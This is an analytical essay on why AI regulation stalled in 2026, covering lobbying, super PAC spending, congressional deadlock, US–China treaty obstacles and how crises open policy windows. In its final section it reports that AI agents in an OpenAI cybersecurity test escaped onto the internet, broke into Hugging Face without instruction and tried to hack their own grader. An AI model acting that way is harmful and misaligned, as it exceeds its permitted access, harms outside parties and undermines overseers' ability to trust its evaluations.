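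AI companies spend heavily on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

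AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have financial backers. The head of one safety group was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, and its main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which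 has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First spent more than its rival, but Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side got the result it wanted.

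The networks then grew cautious, and Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Some of their advertisements promoted candidates on issues other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Viewers learn nothing about AI policy from such advertisements, although the candidates know who paid for them.

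Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race: $4.8 million. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network also lost. But Republicans lost control of both chambers that night, so these defeats are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

Sledge traces the networks' method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Such a fund can influence lawmakers before anyone spends it, and election results would not show that a lawmaker had stayed quiet to avoid becoming a target.

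Olson's logic fits Leading the Future, but it doesn't explain why other companies pay to promote rules that would bind them. They may want a law that also restrains their rivals, as the models of racing would predict. They may also want one that keeps out new competitors, as Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests. Either motive could lead a company to make the same public appeal, so it is more informative to look at the details of the bill it supports, such as whether the rules bind the largest developers most tightly or impose costs that only those developers can afford.

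### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out another difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the damage from exhaust fumes was obvious, whole towns depended on driving.

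House Speaker Mike Johnson made the first half of this argument in September 2026, when he said he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution" but warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). In 2023, Amodei had reasoned similarly about a pause.

If Congress waits until it understands the technology, though, it will face stronger and better-funded opposition from the industry. About half of the $37 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024 was spent in the first nine months of 2026.

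The dilemma matters less for compulsory testing than for fixed limits on a model's abilities, so Johnson's warning is a weaker argument against testing. Lawmakers need to know where the danger begins to set a safe limit, but they need only suspect a danger to require companies to test their models and report the results, which would help lawmakers set limits later. Collingridge also recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and repealing a reporting rule is easier than dismantling a data centre.

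### Where a bill can stop

In both the House and the Senate, a US bill normally has to get through a committee, win a place on the schedule and pass a vote. The president then has to sign it. Opponents can stop the bill at any of these seven points, so if it had an 80 per cent chance at each, and the chances were independent, it would become law about one time in five.

Some steps in passing a law are harder than others. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so the majority party usually needs help from the minority (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress can override a president's veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The Senate can skip most of its own procedure by unanimous consent, but then a single objection can stop the bill. In mid-September, Republican senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent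 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies. He said that passing an AI bill before the midterms would otherwise be "impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

By October, members had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

### Congress in September 2026

The debate became urgent in the second week of September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks and Amodei published the first pacing essay. The table gives the positions that party leaders and senior committee members took in the following days, mostly from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

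| Who | What they did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Opposed new restrictions, which he could veto | The danger is a "hoax", the government already has enough power over the companies, and the country must win the race |
| House Speaker Mike Johnson (Republican) | Signalled no House action before a six-week recess | The fears are overstated, companies can regulate themselves, and a moratorium would lose the lead over China |
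| Senate Majority Leader John Thune (Republican) | Kept working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, without releasing it | It is the right approach, but may not gain support |
| Senate Majority Whip John Barrasso (Republican) | Saw no bill that would get a vote | Time is short and other bills have priority |
| Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz (Republican) | Worked towards a possible committee session on AI bills | The parties may not agree |
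| Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat | Opposed a light-touch federal law that overrides state laws | The public needs strong standards and independent testing |

Johnson's advice that companies should slow themselves down came from David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who argued that worried companies didn't need the government to restrain their competitors. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and if companies agree to slow down together, they risk an antitrust suit like the one consumers filed three days after Johnson repeated the advice.

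The most comprehensive bipartisan bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, shows how a measure can stall even among people who want regulation. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and override state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked it because of the override. Someone who values those state laws may reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one that overrides them.

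Others would accept almost any federal law but hold out for their own version, much as in the game of Chicken. Several safety bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support to reach a final vote.

Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, but the meeting produced the voluntary accord, not a law. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October lawmakers and White House officials had begun to treat the companies' chiefs as a political liability.

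### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate in November and will take over in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so Johnson, Thune and Cruz will no longer be able to block bills by not scheduling them. The 60-vote requirement and Trump's veto will remain. Basu predicted in September that the parties probably wouldn't agree on federal AI regulation before early 2029, whoever won Congress.

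Democrats also disagree with each other. Some want independent testing, while Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, wants to ban superintelligence and has called AI a national emergency. Within days of the election, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, asked the new majority for safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

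The companies also repeated their requests. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. But a day earlier, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) had described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The companies may agree that they want limits but disagree about the ones Amodei proposed.

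Two Democrats and a Republican in the House are forming an AI safety caucus, an informal group that can promote bills but can't pass them. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. These bodies could help members settle on one bill, but they would do less about Trump's objections.

### When inaction is honest disagreement

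Trump and Johnson may believe what they say. If the danger is exaggerated, or if rules would cost more than they save, a government that declines to regulate is acting sensibly, like the developer that doubts the evaluator's value, and its inaction is not a collective action failure.

Trump's record is consistent with sincere disagreement, because he has favoured faster building and lighter regulation since his first day back in office, long before the 2026 campaign donations. Such disagreement also explains why a large majority in favour of "guardrails" doesn't produce a bill, since supporters may mean anything from published safety plans to a ban.

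The senators' reasons fit it less well. Thune, Barrasso and Cruz mostly cited the calendar and the lack of agreement, and Thune was working on a bill himself. Congress also stalls where few people dispute the goal. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has failed to advance several times. In 2024 a Senate working group proposed spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. Republican senator Rick Scott, when asked about AI, pointed out that Congress hadn't even passed a budget.

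The two explanations can also work together. Trump and Johnson didn't need to persuade most members of Congress that the risk was small, because each was in a position to block a bill.

Better evidence could separate the explanations:

- **An open vote.** Leaders decide what reaches the floor, so nobody knows whether the Obernolte–Trahan bill has a majority. If it passed easily once leaders allowed a vote, the schedule had been the obstacle. If members voted it down after a full debate, disagreement would be the likelier cause.
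- **Changes of mind.** Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down. That suggests that beliefs about the danger matter. But Rogers was running in a swing state and may have been following the voters.
- **A deal that includes China.** An opponent who fears losing the race should accept limits if China verifiably accepted the same ones. An opponent who would still refuse must have another reason. If the opponent would accept, the collective action problem lies between the two countries.
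- **Timing of donations.** Outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it". If Massie is right, some members should soften their positions after the money arrives. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded members wouldn't show this, because donors also choose candidates who already agree with them.

### Support at a price

The 91 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll is weaker evidence of public support than it looks, because the reported result doesn't show what people would give up for guardrails. People can want guardrails without wanting to pay higher taxes for inspectors, wait longer for useful products or accept a smaller lead over China. The same poll found that 74 per cent don't trust the leaders of AI companies, so some of those who want guardrails might reject any that the companies propose.

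The best evidence on whether voters support prevention when they know its cost comes from disasters. Gilens and colleagues found majorities for prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. They also cite an earlier survey in which more than 60 per cent of respondents backed spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage. But those respondents knew how much damage the dam would prevent. Nobody can yet give voters such a figure for an AI safety rule, and experts disagree far more about AI than about floods.

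Voters have made some costly choices about AI. In November they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reports, and so gave up whatever jobs and tax revenue the projects would have brought. But stopping a data centre also spares a town the noise and demand for water, which is a much more local benefit than a lower risk of catastrophe.

A useful poll would name a specific rule, such as compulsory testing before release, and randomly vary the drawbacks it describes to each respondent. Some might hear that the rule would cost each household $20 a year, others $200, and others that China would not adopt it. If support fell sharply as the stated drawbacks grew, lawmakers who do nothing may be judging public opinion more accurately than the 91 per cent figure suggests.

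## Why states do not restrain one another

A strict American AI law would not bind developers in China. Within a country, a government can solve a collective action problem by passing a law or enforcing a contract, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. States choose whether to join a treaty, and they can usually leave after giving notice. A treaty therefore lasts only as long as its members think they are better off staying in it.

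States also struggle to check on each other. Training runs take place in guarded data centres, and satellites cannot detect a better training method. States have more to lose than companies do if they fall behind. Courts and police still protect a company that loses sales to its rivals, but a state that falls behind in military technology has only its own forces and its allies to protect it.

### What stands in the way of an AI treaty

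The United States and China together invest more in AI than the rest of the world. Each hopes to build a system capable enough to give it an advantage no rival could match. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that these conditions make binding coordination on frontier AI close to impossible unless a crisis changes them.

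The United States and China object to a treaty for different reasons. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its developers' training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The account of American incentives omits an advantage that a treaty has over a domestic law. A treaty could restrain Chinese companies as well as American ones, which is valuable to anyone who fears Chinese models. China's objection rules out only some inspections. Inspectors could count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing the weights, although they would learn less about what the developer was doing.

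Middle powers might press the United States and China for limits, but they want investment and access to the technology. The British government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. France and Germany lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, and few countries have copied the Act. Most developing countries depend on the United States or China for advanced AI, so they prioritise access. All of these countries would benefit from safer frontier AI, but one that insisted on strict rules could lose data centres to a neighbour with looser ones.

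International bodies can't easily make up for this. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but it cannot overrule its members. When it works by consensus, the least willing government largely decides how strong the text is. Governments also lack shared evidence, because AI companies control most technical tests of their models.

### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

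Some treaties have overcome such obstacles. Barrett compared a successful treaty with a failed one in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The success was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

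The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The remaining countries met their targets overall, partly because Soviet industry had collapsed, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions were about 50 per cent higher in 2012 than in 1990.

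Costs and benefits explain much of the difference between the two treaties. The kind of public good doesn't explain it, because both treaties dealt with a total to which every country contributed. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. In 2000 the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits of $12 billion. Later research has raised estimates of climate damage, but American politicians at the time thought Kyoto was a bad deal for the country.

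Other countries had less to gain from ozone protection than the United States, and some could have left the work to others. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. Members stopped buying CFCs and some products containing them from those countries, and later stopped selling CFCs to them.

To see how such a ban can work, suppose ten equal countries are considering a treaty. Joining leaves a country 3 units worse off, after counting its own environmental benefit. Members don't trade with outsiders, and each lost trading partner leaves a country 1 unit worse off.

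| Other countries that have joined | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −9 | −3 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 |
| 9 | −3 | −9 |

A country does better to stay out of the treaty when fewer than six others have joined, but once more than six have, it does better to join, and the rest follow without further pressure. The difficulty is reaching that point. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so the first to ratify didn't risk losing trade for nothing. The threat to ban trade with countries outside the treaty was also believable, because the ban kept CFC factories from moving to those countries.

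The Kyoto Protocol had no trade ban. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later with 30 per cent added, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving the protocol. A threat to ban trade broadly would have been hard to believe, since factories everywhere used fossil fuels and members would have had to give up much of their own trade.

Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly because richer ones paid them. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of giving up CFCs and allowed developing countries ten more years to do it. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. Both joined within two years. The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones and count those cuts towards their own targets, but it set no limit on the poorer countries'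 emissions.

The chemical industry was also easier to change than the energy industry. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. Coal, oil and gas supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in 1997, nearly every country burned them, and nobody had a cheap replacement on that scale.

### Which treaty AI resembles

| Feature | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Closer match |
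|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Governments disagree about the danger, and a state that holds back alone may lose its lead | Kyoto |
| Trade measures | A few companies supply the advanced chips, so governments could cut off outsiders | Montreal |
| Payments to poorer members | Many countries want chips and models, but no fund offers them in return for accepting limits | Neither |
| Substitutes | No safer product offers the same economic and military power | Kyoto |
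| Number of producers | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China | Montreal |

Each country's gains and losses from restraint matter most, and they may make AI harder to govern than the climate. A country that kept burning coal while others cut back gained some trade but no power over its neighbours, whereas one that kept developing AI while its rival paused might gain both. If governments became as sure of the danger from AI as the Americans were of the danger from ozone loss, they would have reason to restrain their own developers even if others did not.

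Having few producers helps less with AI than it did with CFCs, because two of the countries involved, the United States and China, are so powerful. A trade ban could push a small country into an AI treaty, but no group of treaty members could easily isolate either of those two.

Payments would also be riskier, because advanced chips might strengthen a country's army in a way that refrigerators without CFCs don't. Developing countries nevertheless want access. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries in July 2026, promising to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

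### The hotline and the chip controls

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

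During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both sides, though the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

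Such a hotline could benefit both sides even when they are rivals. If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning could prevent that. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

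A week after the speech, however, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hotline also doesn't slow anyone's development, and a government might hesitate to use it because it would have to tell a rival that one of its own developers had lost control of a model.

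In September, Amodei had suggested to the Security Council that countries start with agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with the alerts and left verification for later.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept limits,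 because a call for cooperation commits China to little. An offer to admit inspectors would be much stronger evidence.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

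These controls may give American developers more room to slow down, since they hold back the nearest rival. But China can't escape them by limiting its AI, whereas a country could escape Montreal's CFC trade ban by joining the treaty. If Washington offered to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify, China would have a reason to accept. Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September.

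Such a trade would be risky for the United States, which couldn't take back the chips if China later broke the deal. Renting out computing power would be safer, since the owner can cut off access, but the November measures restrict that as well. The offer will also lose value as China learns to make better chips.

### Would restraint hand China the lead?

Many American officials and executives argue that if the United States slowed down, China would use the time to overtake it. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Amodei, while announcing a slowdown, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger national security. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

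The argument is strong against a long pause by one country. American restraint would reduce the danger from American models, but China could keep developing its own, and the United States might end up weaker and still exposed to a disaster. The argument is weaker against a short delay, because a leading country can give up part of its lead without losing all of it. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, although Chinese models may not be as far behind. The argument is no reason to reject limits that both countries accept and can verify.

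Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Both countries would still suffer in a disaster. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) pointed out that human extinction would spare neither country, and that terrorists could use AI against both. A lead also gives a country little protection if its own model escapes control.

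How much a shared interest in avoiding disaster restrains governments depends on how likely they think a disaster is. Suppose a government gains 10 from being ahead, loses 10 from being behind, and loses 100 in a disaster. The chance of disaster is the same whether one country races or both do, and zero if both hold back. If China races, the United States does better to race too, because holding back would lose it 10 without reducing the danger. If China holds back, racing gains the United States 10 but risks a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent.

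Below that figure, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties for cheating. Above it, they are in a stag hunt, and reliable verification may be enough. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would put the chance close to zero. So the dispute over whether to trust China is partly about how dangerous AI is.

Some dangers, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen, give neither the United States nor China an advantage over the other. The two governments could agree on safeguards against these dangers even while they compete over everything else.

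## What crises change

A disaster can break the kind of deadlock that has held up AI laws in Congress and AI treaties between states. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years, but it passed a law the year after the spill. Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves a known risk to the top of the political agenda.

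### How a window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of these moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that noticing problems, developing solutions and deciding to act are three separate "streams" rather than steps in a sequence. Attention jumps from problem to problem. Specialists work on solutions for years, often before anyone in power is interested. Politicians' willingness to act depends on elections and the public mood. Policy changes a lot only when all three streams come together, during what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis write in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that most windows close before anyone can use them.

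Attention to a crisis fades faster than anyone can draft a good law, so a draft usually has to exist already. Officials, researchers and lobbyists discuss and revise a proposal for years, cutting its cost and checking whether it would work and whether politicians could accept it. Its backers, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then wait for a problem to attach it to. Having a solution ready also helps keep policymakers' attention, because they are more likely to stay with a problem they know they can address.

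A crisis also weakens opponents. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how authority temporarily concentrates in a few officials or experts, who can bypass the people who would normally block a decision. In Congress, opponents keep their formal powers, but using them is politically riskier when voters are watching. If a crisis raised a bill's chance of passing each of its seven stages from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of becoming law would rise from about 20 to about 70 per cent.

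Not every disaster has this effect. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill was easy to see on television. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania produced fewer concrete results because its harm was much harder to see and politicians were already divided over nuclear power. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups also fight over what an event means, with some trying to widen the issue and others trying to contain it. After an AI accident, for example, the developer might blame one badly configured test, while its critics blame the whole industry.

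Kingdon's account is easier to apply to the past than to the future. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 that said they applied it. They also quote a complaint from an earlier review that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean. When the terms are defined so loosely, a researcher can attribute almost any law that passed to an open policy window.

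### Three crises and what they left behind

Wilkinson and colleagues think an AI crisis could make binding international rules possible, and they look at three earlier crises to see what such rules would need.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the most lasting changes. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and froze lending around the world. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond, and they coordinated guarantees and bailouts. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the international Basel III rules required banks to hold more capital. Regulators now also score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score crosses a set threshold automatically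 faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

Wilkinson and colleagues give several reasons why this response worked. The crisis hit all the major economies at once, so each had a reason to cooperate, and officials broadly agreed on how the panic had spread. The institutions that took charge already existed. But rich countries wrote most of the rules, and poorer ones had to accept them.

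The WannaCry attack changed less. In May 2017 this program, which locked computers' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government then centralised its handling of cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack clarified that states shouldn't target hospitals, although a UN expert group had already developed norms for cyberspace by 2015.

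COVID-19 was by far the worst of the three, with an estimated 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths, yet it produced few lasting international arrangements. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020 but couldn't enforce its advice. Sweden relied on voluntary measures, while China imposed mandatory quarantines. Governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but it contains no binding commitments on fair access to vaccines or on steady funding for preparedness.

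Whether a disaster leads to lasting reform depends on more than its size. Wilkinson and colleagues expect such reform when the harm is undeniable, it falls on all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and a body with a mandate already exists. An AI failure that froze the world's payment systems might meet all four conditions. If someone used AI to design a pathogen and two governments blamed each other for it, the crisis would probably fail to meet most of them.

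### Preparing before the crisis

Most of the paper's recommendations follow from the last of those conditions. Governments should draft agreements now so they can adopt them quickly later. Each draft would settle the main obligations, the wording and the means of enforcement, and would come in modules that negotiators could match to the crisis. Governments would also agree on red lines, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and on the consequences of crossing them.

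The precedent is the Montreal Protocol amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many products. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016.

Other recommendations concern who acts and with what tools:

- Public AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises and the money to perform it, and their experts would form rapid-response teams with allied countries.
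- Governments would open back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.
- Developers would build in ways to shut a model down, and would share information about failures with governments through channels set up beforehand.
- Several countries would investigate an incident together, so that they could agree on its cause in public.
- Officials would rehearse with simulated crises.
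- Poorer countries would get help to prepare, so that others didn't simply impose the new rules on them.

Some of these proposals face the same obstacles they are meant to get round. If the United States and China can't agree on a treaty, they may not agree on a draft of one either. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that a draft commits nobody to anything, and that governments can leave the hardest questions, such as who gives up how much sovereignty, until later. But those questions have blocked agreement so far, and a crisis leaves even less time to settle them. The domestic measures look more promising, since a country can fund its own institute or rehearse its response without a rival's consent.

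Having policy drafts ready also doesn't ensure that governments adopt good ones. Governments in a hurry are likely to choose from the drafts that already exist, and the best-funded groups can afford to prepare the most.

### The crises that changed nothing

The claim that crises create institutions has a selection problem. Suppose 100 crises occur and ten of them lead to lasting institutions. A historian who starts from those ten institutions will find a crisis behind every one, even though only one crisis in ten produced a lasting institution. To estimate that rate, the historian would have to start from a list of crises that includes the forgotten ones.

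Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this by including COVID-19 and mentioning climate change as another global threat that has produced weak commitments. But they picked their cases for variety, so we can't use them to estimate how often a crisis leads to reform, and three cases are too few to tell which of four conditions matters most. The WHO was more than 70 years old when COVID-19 arrived, so having an institution in place is not enough.

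Governments adopted the HFC amendment without any sudden disaster. The proposal already existed, and they acted on it when their politics aligned. Kingdon likewise thought that a change of government or a shift in the balance of power in Congress could motivate action. People who want AI rules may therefore not need to wait for a catastrophe, and the first one might do damage that no later rule could repair.

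### Panic and neglect

Even when a crisis increases funding, the increase can be temporary. In 2017 the World Bank described the world's approach to pandemics as "one of panic and neglect", with money arriving during a serious outbreak and stopping once media attention faded. According to estimates reported by Think Global Health, from 1990 to 2021 donors gave poorer countries about $6.5 billion to prepare for pandemics, less than 1% of health aid. That averages about $200 million a year, even including the first two years of COVID-19. A G20 panel then asked donors for an extra $75 billion over five years, or $15 billion a year.

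The United States later withdrew much of the new money. In *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026), the public health research group Trust for America's Health counts about $12.4 billion of COVID-era funding that the federal government has terminated. Terminations affected more than $8.9 billion for disease tracking and laboratories, in a year when those laboratories were handling 48 measles outbreaks. Congress held the regular budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at about $9.1 billion for 2026, but the group reports that the agency's workforce had fallen by roughly 28 per cent in under two years.

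Fleming, Smith and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2025, public grants for coronavirus vaccine research also surged and then fell steeply, especially in the United States. Environmental Health News' *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid* describes how the US health department cut off work on drugs and vaccines against other viruses, citing the end of the COVID emergency. In May 2026 an international monitoring board concluded that the world was not safer from pandemics (WHO, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, 2026).

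Some of this decline is reasonable, since mass COVID testing does not need to continue forever. Some of it also reflects an administration with other priorities as well as fading attention. The research cuts are harder to defend, because the end of one epidemic does not make Ebola less dangerous. It is also unclear how much protection the money buys. Think Global Health cites cross-country comparisons in which COVID-19 infections were more closely linked to trust in government than to health-care capacity.

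The bank rules have lasted better, perhaps because they continue unless someone acts to end them. Congress had to pass another law to loosen parts of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2018. Emergency grants, by contrast, run out unless somebody renews them.

### Near misses

People often take a near-disaster as reassurance, when it should warn them before the harm is done. On many space shuttle flights before 2003, foam broke off the fuel tank without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

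A run of near misses is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If AI agents had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe each time they broke out of a test, ten breakouts in a row would still end harmlessly about 35 per cent of the time. The reason the harm was small matters more than the number of near misses. A safeguard that stopped these agents may well stop the next ones, but if the agents weren't capable of doing much damage, stronger ones might be.

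### Two alarms in 2026

The first of the year's two main alarms came in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Although no law required it to, the company held the model back from general release and gave access to selected organisations so that they could first find and repair flaws in their own systems. The alarm was a warning about what the model could do rather than a response to an attack, so voters saw no damage.

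In July, during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this, and Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

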